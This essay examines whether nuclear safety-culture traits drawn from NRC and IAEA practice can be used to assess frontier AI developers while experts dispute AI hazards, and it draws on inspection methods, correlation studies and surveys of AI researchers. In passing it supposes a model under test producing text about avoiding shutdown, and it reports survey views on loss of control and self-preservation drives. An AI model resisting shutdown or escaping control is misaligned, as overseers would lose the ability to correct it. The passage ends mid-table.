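# Judging Safety Culture at Frontier AI Developers Without Agreed Safe Practice

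## What nuclear safety-culture traits ask of an organization

Safety culture is the set of values and behaviour by which an organization puts safety ahead of competing goals such as output, schedule and cost. It includes how seriously people take written rules and what they do when no rule applies. The idea comes from nuclear power, and several writers on AI governance now propose to assess the companies that build the most capable AI systems in the same way. But nuclear inspectors judge conduct at a plant against engineering standards that their whole industry accepts. AI has far fewer accepted standards, and its experts still disagree about which dangers are real.

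An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" to nuclear safety in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term caught on before anyone had settled what it meant or how to check for it. The group tried to settle both questions in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which says that an organization has a safety culture when safety issues get, ahead of everything else, "the attention warranted by their significance". Applying this definition requires someone who can tell how significant an issue is.

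The IAEA group expected plant managers to respond to its advice by saying, "But this is what we do already". Attitudes can't be observed directly, so the group asked about the behavior they produce. Its questions included whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and how managers talk to staff about the delay when a restart is late for safety reasons. The group offered its longer list of such questions as an aid to self-examination and warned against using it as a yes/no checklist, since people can carry out good practices mechanically.

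### The ten traits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, took up safety culture in response to problems at nuclear plants. After workers at the Millstone power station suffered retaliation for whistleblowing, the NRC responded in 1996 with a policy on the freedom to raise concerns. In 2002 a degraded reactor vessel head was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant, and investigators named weak safety culture as a root cause. The NRC then changed its oversight programme to help inspectors detect such weaknesses earlier. Its 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists nine traits of a good safety culture and says that others might also matter.

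By then the regulator, the industry's own institute and the IAEA were each using different terms for much the same thing, and the industry asked for a shared vocabulary. Over four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013, panellists from the NRC, the industry and the public sorted the competing terms into groups, added decision making as a tenth trait, and wrote narrower descriptions, called attributes, under each trait. The NRC published the result in March 2014 as NUREG-2165, *Safety Culture Common Language*. It lists ten traits and 40 attributes, with examples of conduct that would show each attribute.

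| Trait | What it asks, in plain words | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show by their decisions, budgets and rewards that safety comes first | 8 |
| Problem identification and resolution | People report problems early, find the causes and fix the serious ones fast | 4 |
| Personal accountability | Everyone answers for safety in their own work | 3 |
| Work processes | Managers plan and control work so that safety margins hold | 4 |
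| Continuous learning | The organization looks for lessons in its own record and in other people's | 4 |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can report a safety worry without fear of punishment | 2 |
| Effective safety communication | People share what others need to know to work safely, including the reasons for decisions | 4 |
| Respectful work environment | Colleagues trust one another and take differing opinions seriously | 4 |
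| Questioning attitude | People resist complacency and challenge what they find and what they assume | 4 |
| Decision making | Choices that affect safety are systematic, and lean towards caution | 3 |

The document has less legal force than it appears to. NRC staff issued it for information and state that it is not policy, although they also planned to build parts of it into the Reactor Oversight Process, under which inspectors assess operating plants. It carries weight because the NRC and the industry it regulates agreed on the wording.

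In its slides for the last workshop, *Nuclear Safety Culture Common Language* (2013), the NRC asked participants whether each draft example clearly described its attribute and whether the examples overlapped too much. Both questions were about editing the examples, and the agenda had no item on what makes a reactor dangerous.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what the AI field has failed to learn from past technological disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a set of parts a company can acquire, as the table of ten items above might suggest. The paper argues that culture performs no safety action itself but affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, for instance whether a junior pilot may overrule a senior one when safety demands it. An assessor who accepts this will spend less time checking whether a company has a reporting channel and more time finding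 out what happened to the last person who used it.

### Questioning attitude and conservative decision-making

Two traits matter most for what follows because both concern what people do when they are unsure. The NRC text defines a questioning attitude as the trait by which individuals "avoid complacency and continuously challenge existing conditions and activities" to find "discrepancies that might result in error or inappropriate action". Its four attributes are understanding that nuclear technology is special and can fail in unpredictable ways, stopping when conditions are uncertain, challenging assumptions, and planning for mistakes even when success looks likely.

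Suppose an operator is about to begin a routine pump test when one of three gauges shows the coolant level falling. The other two are steady and the odd gauge has misread before, so the easy explanation is a faulty instrument. In one of the NRC's examples, staff do not automatically blame the instrument for an abnormal reading, and they investigate it thoroughly before work continues. Following that example, the operator delays the test, tells the supervisor and asks for someone who knows the gauge. Even if the gauge turns out to be broken and the plant has lost about an hour, the operator has acted well.

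The IAEA group had earlier listed the questions such a person asks before starting a task, among them "Do I have the necessary knowledge to proceed?" and "What can go wrong?" It thought trained staff would run through these almost automatically for routine work. New work calls for more deliberate thought, and if a new task matters for safety, the group expected the answers to be set out beforehand in written procedures.

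The second entry is what the NRC calls conservative bias, an attribute of the decision-making trait. Conservative decision-making is a more natural name. Individuals favour "prudent choices over those that are simply allowable", so the discussion does not end once the rules permit an action. A proposed action must also be "determined to be safe to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop".

The last phrase is about the burden of proof. Suppose two sets of instruments disagree about how much cooling water is reaching the core. No procedure requires a shutdown yet, and a shutdown would be expensive. Nobody has shown whether the reactor is safe or in danger, so a shift manager who waits for proof of danger will keep it running. The NRC text instead supports a manager who shuts it down because nobody has shown it to be safe. Under that text, senior managers should reinforce the expectation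 of a shutdown "when the condition of the reactor is uncertain", as well as when procedures call for one or the safety margin has shrunk too far.

Both managers make the same decision when the evidence clearly shows safety or clearly shows danger. They decide differently only when the evidence is inconclusive. How much an organization gives up through conservative decision-making therefore depends on how often its evidence is inconclusive and how much more evidence it needs to settle the question.

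Both entries allow for action. The IAEA group wanted regulators to be generally conservative about new problems, but also to leave room for innovation and not insist on methods that had worked in the past. It expected a well-judged mixture of conservatism and innovation to improve safety.

### Hazard, risk and agreed safe practice

An assessor has to distinguish several ideas that people confuse in everyday speech. A hazard is something that can cause harm. The NRC text names three that reactor staff should keep in mind: radioactive by-products, the concentration of energy in the core, and decay heat, which the fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops.

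Risk combines how likely a hazard is to lead to harm with how bad the harm would be. Engineers often grade the two separately. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes an international standard for electronic safety systems under which failures are classed as "frequent" if their yearly chance is above 1 in 1,000 and "incredible" if it is below 1 in 10 million. A separate severity scale runs from "negligible", for minor injuries, to "catastrophic", for several deaths. Two people can agree that a hazard exists and still place it at opposite ends of the likelihood scale.

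Agreed safe practice is the set of standards that competent people in an industry accept as defining safe design and operation. Some of the standards for reactors are numerical. Wasil and colleagues report that a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The NRC has also set a goal of limiting the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face.

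Such figures allow for some residual risk, which the IAEA group openly said regulators accept when they adopt standards. A limit on core damage reflects a judgement about how much danger is tolerable. It is usable only because engineers also share methods for estimating whether a design meets it. An industry could set a limit without shared methods, but nobody could then check whether a design met it.

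### From reactors to AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The cutoff is partly a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so a company that stops improving its models can drop out of the group.

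Proposals to assess safety culture at frontier AI developers have drawn on nuclear practice from early on. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to make a positive case that they keep risks below limits set by a regulator, and that evidence about safety culture could form part of that case. Their model was the IAEA's teams of international experts, who visit a plant, watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and review the plant's record of past decisions. Under their proposal, an AI developer might need a high enough score from a similar independent assessment. Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors periodically examine safety culture and other slower-changing matters in depth, while automated checks track what changes daily. In October 2026 David Robinson, who formerly led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called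 for AI companies to run like nuclear plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Some AI developers are already being scored on safety culture, with weaker evidence than the IAEA's teams collect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes the criterion "The company has a strong risk culture". It gives one developer 75% on this criterion because the developer's published framework explicitly mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. The score rests on a statement in a policy document, and that statement closely resembles the reply that the IAEA's advisers had learned to expect from plant managers in 1991.

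Better evidence would fix that weakness, at least in principle. A deeper weakness is the lack of agreement on what the evidence should show. Wasil and colleagues offer illustrative limits that a regulator might set for AI, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. These limits have the same form as the core-damage limit but lack the agreement that makes it work. Even the meaning of "safe" was in doubt not long ago. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, the record of a January 2023 workshop held by a research centre at Northwestern University, lists defining a safe AI system as the first challenge the field must overcome.

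People who study the nuclear comparison know about this gap. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and lists disagreement about risks among the differences that critics raise. Hatz does not think these differences make the comparison worthless, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies more directly, in defence of an international AI agency, that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could pose significant national security challenges. That agreement may be enough to found an agency on, but it is much too general to help someone decide whether a particular team was right to go ahead with a particular training run.

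David Manheim wrote in 2023 that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which AI in general lacks. Another obstacle he named is that people pay attention to dangers they meet every day or that can hurt them personally, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. A third is that most safety cultures develop around routines such as checklists and drills, which suit present dangers better than the ones AI is likely to bring. He still saw promise in systematic risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

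Like the other obstacles, the lack of agreement makes a safety culture hard to build, but it also makes one hard to recognize. The operator who held up the pump test was right by a standard that the plant and its inspector share, and would be right even if the gauge turned out to be broken. When an engineer at an AI developer wants to halt a training run that most colleagues consider harmless, an inspector has no comparable standard for telling a questioning attitude from a minority opinion. So it is unclear what the traits can mean where people disagree about the risks, and whose view of the risks an assessor would be using if they applied the traits anyway.

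## Which traits depend on agreed engineering standards

Some traits of a healthy safety culture mean little without a technical standard, while others hardly need one. Applying the nuclear traits to an AI developer requires knowing which are which. A simple test is to imagine two assessors who watch the same conduct but disagree about whether the hazard behind it is real. The trait needs a standard if this disagreement would lead them to different verdicts, and can do without one otherwise.

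The test works better on the 40 attributes than on the ten traits, because a single trait can include attributes of both kinds. Ten of the attributes are sorted below, based on the examples of good conduct that the NRC published with each. The NRC does not divide them this way, and a reasonable assessor might move one or two.

| Need for a standard | Attribute | Conduct in the NRC's examples | Reason for the placing |
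|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be judged without one | Design margins | Staff run safety equipment well within its design requirements | Someone must first have set the requirements |
| Cannot be judged without one | Procedure adherence | Staff operate equipment only as approved procedures direct | Obedience protects people only if the procedure is sound |
| Cannot be judged without one | Identification (of problems) | Staff recognize deviations from standards and report them early | A deviation needs something to deviate from |
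| Needed in part | Challenge the unknown | Staff stop when equipment responds unexpectedly, and investigate | Anyone can see whether work stopped, but "unexpected" presupposes a prediction |
| Needed in part | Conservative bias | Managers assume the worse case when information is incomplete, and shut down when the safety margin has shrunk too far | Anyone can see who had to prove what, but "too far" needs a limit |
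| Needed in part | Evaluation (of problems) | Staff trace causes, and investigate each problem as thoroughly as its significance requires | Anyone can see whether staff looked for causes, but significance needs a scale |
| Hardly needed | Alternate process for raising concerns | Staff can take a worry, in confidence, to someone outside their chain of management, and get a prompt answer | The channel exists and works, or it doesn't |
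| Hardly needed | Opinions are valued | Leaders invite and listen to differing opinions | It concerns how people treat a dissenter, who may be wrong |
| Hardly needed | Basis for decisions | Leaders explain what they expect to happen and when they would abort | Staff either heard the reasons or did not |
| Hardly needed | Accountability for decisions | One identifiable person answers for each important safety decision | Records and interviews can establish who decided |

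Procedure adherence is one of the traits that depend on agreed engineering standards. Without them, a company can still write procedures and an assessor can still check whether staff follow them, but that check establishes only that the company keeps its own rules. In one of the NRC's examples, staff review a procedure before starting work to confirm that it suits the job, and nobody can judge that review without knowing what a suitable procedure would contain.

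Assessors of an AI developer need to take the most care with the middle group of traits. Suppose a model's error suddenly jumps during training, and the engineers pause the run until they know why. Both imaginary assessors would credit them with challenging the unknown, since everyone in the field expects a fairly smooth error curve. But suppose the engineers carry on after a model under test produces text about avoiding shutdown. An assessor who considers this text a warning sign would conclude that they are rationalizing an anomaly, while one who thinks the model is imitating science fiction from its training data would see no anomaly.

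Even the attributes that depend least on engineering standards require a little technical judgment. The NRC expects the alternative channel for raising concerns to resolve them "appropriately", and an assessor who can verify that an independent person replied within a week may be unable to tell whether the reply was right. An outsider can still see most of what these attributes require. They mainly describe how an organization treats its people, so a developer could do well on all of them while badly misjudging the hazard.

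### How the NRC anchors an assessment

The NRC conducts its own full culture assessments only at plants already in trouble. Its inspectors grade each failure they find by its importance for safety, with green for the least serious and white and yellow for more serious ones. The NRC uses these grades and performance indicators to place each plant in one of five columns, and it watches a plant more closely the further right its column is. A plant in the fourth column receives a full culture assessment. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), an internal NRC study, reports that only five plants had received one since 2006.

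The assessors follow Attachment 02 to Inspection Procedure 95003, which the NRC issued in April 2025. They start from performance deficiencies, which are foreseeable and preventable failures by the operator to meet a requirement or standard. The team selects questions relevant to the deficiencies that led to the inspection, including at least one question on each trait. It then decides independently whether a weak trait helped cause each deficiency. The NRC reminds the team that a deficiency may have nothing to do with culture.

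Assessors read the plant's investigations of its own failures, minutes of management meetings and a sample of staff performance reviews to see how managers balance safety against production. They hold focus groups whose members the NRC picks at random. They also observe people at work, and may count how often supervisors mention deadlines compared with safety. For every trait, at least two people must collect information independently and the team must use at least two methods.

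The NRC calls an insight valid when several methods give consistent results, and reliable when several team members reach consistent results. That meaning of "valid" is narrower than the usual one in research, where a valid measure captures what it is supposed to capture.

Consistency does catch some mistakes. It can expose an interviewer who asks leading questions, or a department that has rehearsed its answers but works differently on the plant floor. It can't expose a mistake that every assessor shares. Suppose each assessor's score is the sum of the true state of the culture, *c*, a bias, *b*, that the whole team has because its members use the same yardstick, and an individual error, *e*. Two assessors then report:

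*c* + *b* + *e*₁ and *c* + *b* + *e*₂

Their scores differ by *e*₁ − *e*₂, the difference between their individual errors. The shared bias *b* cancels out, so the closeness of the two scores is no evidence about its size. More assessors or more methods would reduce the effect of the individual errors but not *b*.

At a reactor, the requirements limit this bias because the assessors did not write them and the operator has to meet them anyway. An AI developer has fewer such requirements. A team of assessors who all believe that some capability is dangerous could interview its staff, read its documents and sit in on its meetings, and find the same complacency with each method. Their finding would be valid and reliable in the NRC's sense, but mistaken if the capability were harmless.

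The NRC's records show how much its picture of culture depends on the way inspectors apply the requirements. When inspectors think a weakness in, say, decision-making was the main cause of a failure, they label the finding with that weakness. They labelled about 80% of green findings each year from 2007 to 2021, and McKenna takes this steady rate as a sign that inspectors understand the system. The rate is evidence of consistency, with the limits just described. The number of green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, and NRC staff concluded that the main cause was a change in how the agency screened them.

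If a plant receives enough labels of the same kind, the NRC can issue a formal notice of concern about its culture. After the agency raised the threshold in 2015, no plant crossed it for human performance or for finding and fixing problems, although inspectors continued to see weaknesses. Raising the threshold could therefore make culture appear to improve across the industry even if nothing changed at the plants.

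### Checking culture scores against outcomes

One remedy is to compare culture scores with events that the assessors did not help define. For a long time, there was little such evidence for nuclear power. In *Safety Culture: A Survey of the State-of-the-Art*, a review for an NRC advisory committee, Sorensen (2002) found that data linking culture to safe operation were easier to find for chemical plants, and that reliable indicators still had to be identified.

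The fullest American attempt since then is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014). It used a survey from the summer of 2010, whose organizers picked about 100 people at random from each site. The survey produced 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the United States. Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers cut the original 110 statements to 60, averaged each site's answers, and compared the averages with 11 performance measures for 2010 and again for 2011.

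Four of the 11 measures count the culture labels that NRC inspectors gave each plant, or the formal concerns based on those labels. A match between those counts and the survey partly shows that staff and inspectors have similar opinions of the culture. The other seven measures are closer to outcomes. In the table, a negative correlation means that plants with better culture scores had fewer problems, and "n.s." means the correlation is too small to be statistically significant.

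| Outcome measure | 2010 | 2011 | Nearest equivalent at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation | −0.37 | −0.27 | No common definition of an emergency stop |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 | No comparable count for each company |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.30 | No inspectorate that ranks developers against shared requirements |
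| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 | No physical quantity with agreed limits |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) | No shared rule for what counts as one |
| Power output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.31 | Service outages, which say little about the main hazards |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) | Injury records, which say even less |

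Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The largest correlation in the table, −0.45, means that culture scores account for about 20% of the variation between plants in chemical impurities. The links are modest, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain them. Of the 22 correlations with the overall score (11 measures in each of two years), 13 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

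Staff tended to take more concerns to the NRC at plants where they rated questioning attitude lower in the survey (the correlation was −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). Morrow and colleagues suggest that these staff may have had less confidence in their plant's own way of handling problems. Scores for personal responsibility had little relation to most outcomes, probably because nearly everyone agreed that raising concerns was their duty.

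These findings do not show that good culture causes good performance. Some of the 2010 events happened before the survey, and people at a plant that has just had an emergency shutdown may rate its culture lower as a result. Morrow and colleagues say that the study's design cannot establish causation, that no threshold separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and that nobody knows whether the results hold in other industries.

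Frontier AI also has too few companies for this method. A correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant across 63 sites, but across six companies it would have to exceed 0.8, far stronger than anything in the nuclear data. Even if an AI regulator defined emergency stops now, it could wait many years for a meaningful test unless it could compare teams within companies or include many smaller developers.

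McKenna used 15 years of records and a different indicator. Among plants under the lightest oversight, 42% of those with 14 or more findings labelled for human performance in a year moved to closer oversight the next year, compared with 18% of those with fewer such findings. The pattern was almost the same for labels about finding and fixing problems. An earlier NRC review, in 2014, found no correlation between formal notices about culture and plant performance.

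The newer result supports culture assessment less than it appears to. Inspectors give a culture label to about four findings in five, so a plant with many labels is mostly a plant with many findings. The data may show only that plants with many small failures tend to have larger ones later, which is useful to know but doesn't depend on the idea of safety culture. According to the same review, none of the five plants that had a full assessment has fallen back into the worst columns. That is encouraging, but the NRC has no similar plants without a full assessment to compare them with.

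The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a safety culture questionnaire. Siegl, Clarke and colleagues tested it on 3,480 workers at 15 of Britain's 17 nuclear licensees and reported the results in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*. The final version has 60 questions on six dimensions, including one called challenge, which includes a questioning attitude. Workers' answers explained 48% of the variation in how they rated their organization's safety performance and 17% of the variation in how they rated their own.

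The same people supplied the answers and the ratings, so a generally contented worker would score high on both. The researchers therefore asked 67 of the regulator's inspectors to rate the organizations they inspected on 11 indicators. The organizations that inspectors rated highly also scored higher on all six dimensions. But Siegl and colleagues left out plant safety data because they could not find a common criterion for comparing sites as different as operating reactors, waste stores and defence facilities.

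Even within one well-regulated industry, the researchers fell back on the judgement of inspectors, who had years of experience with shared requirements. The questions might transfer to an AI developer. Shaw (2023), the regulator's lead on the project, says in *Development of a safety culture model and measure* that other hazardous industries may adapt the questions, but warns that the results may be inaccurate without new testing. Such a test would need an independent measure of how safely each AI developer operates, and people who disagree about the hazards would choose different measures.

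### What Davis-Besse rested on

The Davis-Besse case, which led the NRC to try to detect weak cultures sooner, centered on physical damage. In February 2002, workers at the Ohio plant found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only the lid's thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure water at that spot. That September, the NRC's task force reported many causes, including a poor environment for raising concerns and the lack of a questioning attitude.

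By late 2003 the company had replaced the lid and completed other repairs, but the NRC still would not let the reactor restart because the company had not made enough progress on safety culture. *Chillin’ at the NRC*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the agency, recounts this as a case in which the NRC took culture seriously.

Everyone could accept the finding because anyone could see the cavity and measure how much steel was missing, and no competent engineer thought a reactor should run in that state. The dispute was only about how people had let it happen. Investigators could work backwards from the cavity to the warning signs and ask who had explained them away.

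Before the discovery, the plant's culture had not stood out. The task force found that the NRC's guidance on checking how plants handled employees' concerns had failed to reveal existing problems. An inspector who had called the plant complacent in 2001 might have been right, but would have struggled to prove it. If the lid had turned out to be sound, many people would have remembered that inspector as an alarmist, although the staff's habits would have been just as bad.

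An AI developer may never produce evidence as plain as a hole in a lid. If a model does something alarming in a test, people can agree on every line of the log and still dispute whether it was a near miss or a quirk of the test. The assessor then has to defend a finding about the developer's safety culture without physical damage to settle the dispute.

### Rules made while experts disagreed

Nuclear engineering has been less settled than a simple contrast with AI suggests. Nuclear experts have had bitter disputes about safety, and regulators wrote binding rules before the experts had resolved them.

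The most famous dispute concerned emergency core cooling. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses its cooling water, and emergency systems must flood the core before decay heat ruins the fuel. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the start of 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the model core. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, issued interim criteria that year. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups challenged them in public hearings that ran from January 1972 into 1973. Some engineers from the Commission's own laboratories also testified that they had doubts about the calculations.

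The Commission ended the argument about practice with a rule adopted at the end of 1973. The calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) in such an accident, 100 °F below the interim limit. Operators also had to make pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more decay heat than the standard figure. Nobody had yet tested the emergency systems in a real reactor accident of this kind, and the critics were not satisfied. But inspectors could now tell whether a plant complied without deciding which experts had been right. The rule was strict because knowledge was limited, and in 1988, when more was known, the NRC allowed more realistic calculations, provided that operators accounted for the uncertainty.

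The dispute over low doses of radiation has lasted longer. US regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, all the way down to zero. Critics of this linear no-threshold model argue that small doses do less harm than it predicts, or none. It is hard to settle the dispute by studying exposed people, because the model predicts few extra cancers compared with the number that occur anyway.

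Besides setting fixed dose limits, the NRC requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Operators must therefore reduce even a dose within the limits if they reasonably can, which is close to a legal requirement to prefer the prudent choice over the merely allowable one. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider both the model and the rule as part of a revision of its regulations due by November 2026.

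That order matters for culture assessment whatever the NRC decides. Under the present rule, an assessor would count it as good practice if a manager spent money to halve a dose that was already within the limit. If the NRC replaced the rule with fixed limits alone, the same spending would become optional and some would call it waste, even though neither the manager's conduct nor the evidence about cancer had changed.

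Binding rules can therefore settle what people must do, and give assessors of AI developers something to judge them by, long before experts agree on the science. But rules were easier to write in the nuclear disputes because both sides accepted a quantity that a rule could limit. Both sides in the cooling hearings agreed that overheated fuel was dangerous and argued about how hot it would get, and both sides of the radiation dispute can measure a dose. Nuclear regulators also have a formal procedure for combining experts' rival models of a hazard such as earthquakes, which again assumes that the experts are estimating the same thing. Where AI experts share such a quantity, a regulator could set a cautious limit while they continue to argue. Where they dispute whether there is a hazard at all, a regulator could still impose a rule, but compliance would show only that the developer had obeyed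 it, not whether its staff had taken the right danger seriously.

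## What AI experts dispute and what they agree on

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer asks to halt a training run for fear of some harm, and four colleagues object. One thinks the harm is not a safety issue. Another accepts that it is but considers it very unlikely. A third expects harm from another source, such as criminals who obtain the finished model. The fourth shares the engineer's fear but thinks halting this run would do nothing to prevent the harm. An assessor who records all four objections as "disagreement about risk" loses most of the useful information, because each affects a different part of the assessment.

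Surveys of AI experts contain evidence of all four disputes. They also include forecasts of when machines will match people. Newspapers tend to lead with those dates, which reveal little about hazard. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is inevitable. Those who said yes were more likely than the rest to worry about human extinction or loss of control, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

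### Which harms count as safety matters

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They expect many AI safety researchers to accept this broad definition. But they argue that, in practice, the same researchers often treat bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as marginal, and use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophes from future systems.

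A case in *Unsafe at any AUC* shows why the definition of safety matters to an assessor. A US health-care model selected patients for extra care, using their past health-care costs as a measure of how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias and still missed the flaw. An assessor who defines safety broadly would call this a lapse in questioning attitude, because nobody challenged the assumption that costs reflect illness, while one who reserves "safety" for catastrophes would leave the case out of the assessment.

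AI researchers worry about many different things. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues collected 4,260 usable survey responses from researchers who had published AI papers. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable and irreversible disaster.

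That 3.4% is often cited, but it covers only answers the researchers classed as existential risk. They put answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment in separate categories, and adding all of these gives 12% at most. The question also allowed only one worry. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, let people rate each scenario separately in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian business press, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% saw it in a powerful AI with badly set goals. Both surveys found much more concern about misinformation than about rogue AI, but rogue AI was a fringe worry in the first and one that nearly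 half the field shared in the second.

### How likely severe harm is

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3% because some respondents gave very high probabilities. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

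The group had invited 19,874 people who published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, since their companies now publish less at those venues. So the survey is least informative about the people whose culture an assessor would examine.

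Some researchers also object to how the survey questions are asked. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for a probability hides how uncertain they are. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made its methods look weaker than they are. Low response rates are no reason to prefer either side, since O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their own survey.

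Who is asked can affect the results more than how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question, and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reported a median of 25% among 59 attendees at a 2026 summit on existential security. A commenter on the survey pointed out that people worried about present-day harms would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

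The figure of 10% appears repeatedly in the 2026 debate, but it refers to quite different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* attributes it to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's panel of experts, and IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* attributes it to the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. A Swedish poll in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* indicates how much such figures vary.

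| Reported by | Who answered | Outcome in question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no date | Median 10% |
| NDTV | More than 270 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| IBTimes Australia | Geoffrey Hinton | Death of all humans within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
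| Omni | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%, and some say that nobody knows enough to estimate |

A severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so someone could accept the MIT panel's 10% and still put the chance of extinction at nearly zero. People who quote these figures often fail to distinguish extinction from lesser harms. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, described AI Impacts' result as roughly a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". AI Impacts' question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive.

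For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it was that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then directly caused by AI. Comparing the two answers shows how much of a respondent's pessimism is about AI. In the institute's 2022 tournament, which used a similar threshold, the median AI specialist gave an AI catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on earlier predictions, gave about 2%. The forecasters most and least worried about AI nevertheless made similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. If that still holds, a few more years of ordinary evidence may not narrow their disagreement about catastrophe.

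The *International AI Safety Report*, which the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of some 30 governments, described the same division in January 2025. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought the stakes justified attention.

The likelihood of catastrophe affects how much caution an assessor should expect, since the NRC ties the depth of an investigation to the significance of the problem. If a team spends a week investigating one odd test result, an assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% might think that too little time, while one who puts it at 0.1% might think it too much.

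Even if experts agreed on how large the risk is, they could still disagree about how much is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security professionals about acceptable risk for *AI and the Future of National Security*. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

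### What would cause it

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 responses, which fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. The other group saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation.

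| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
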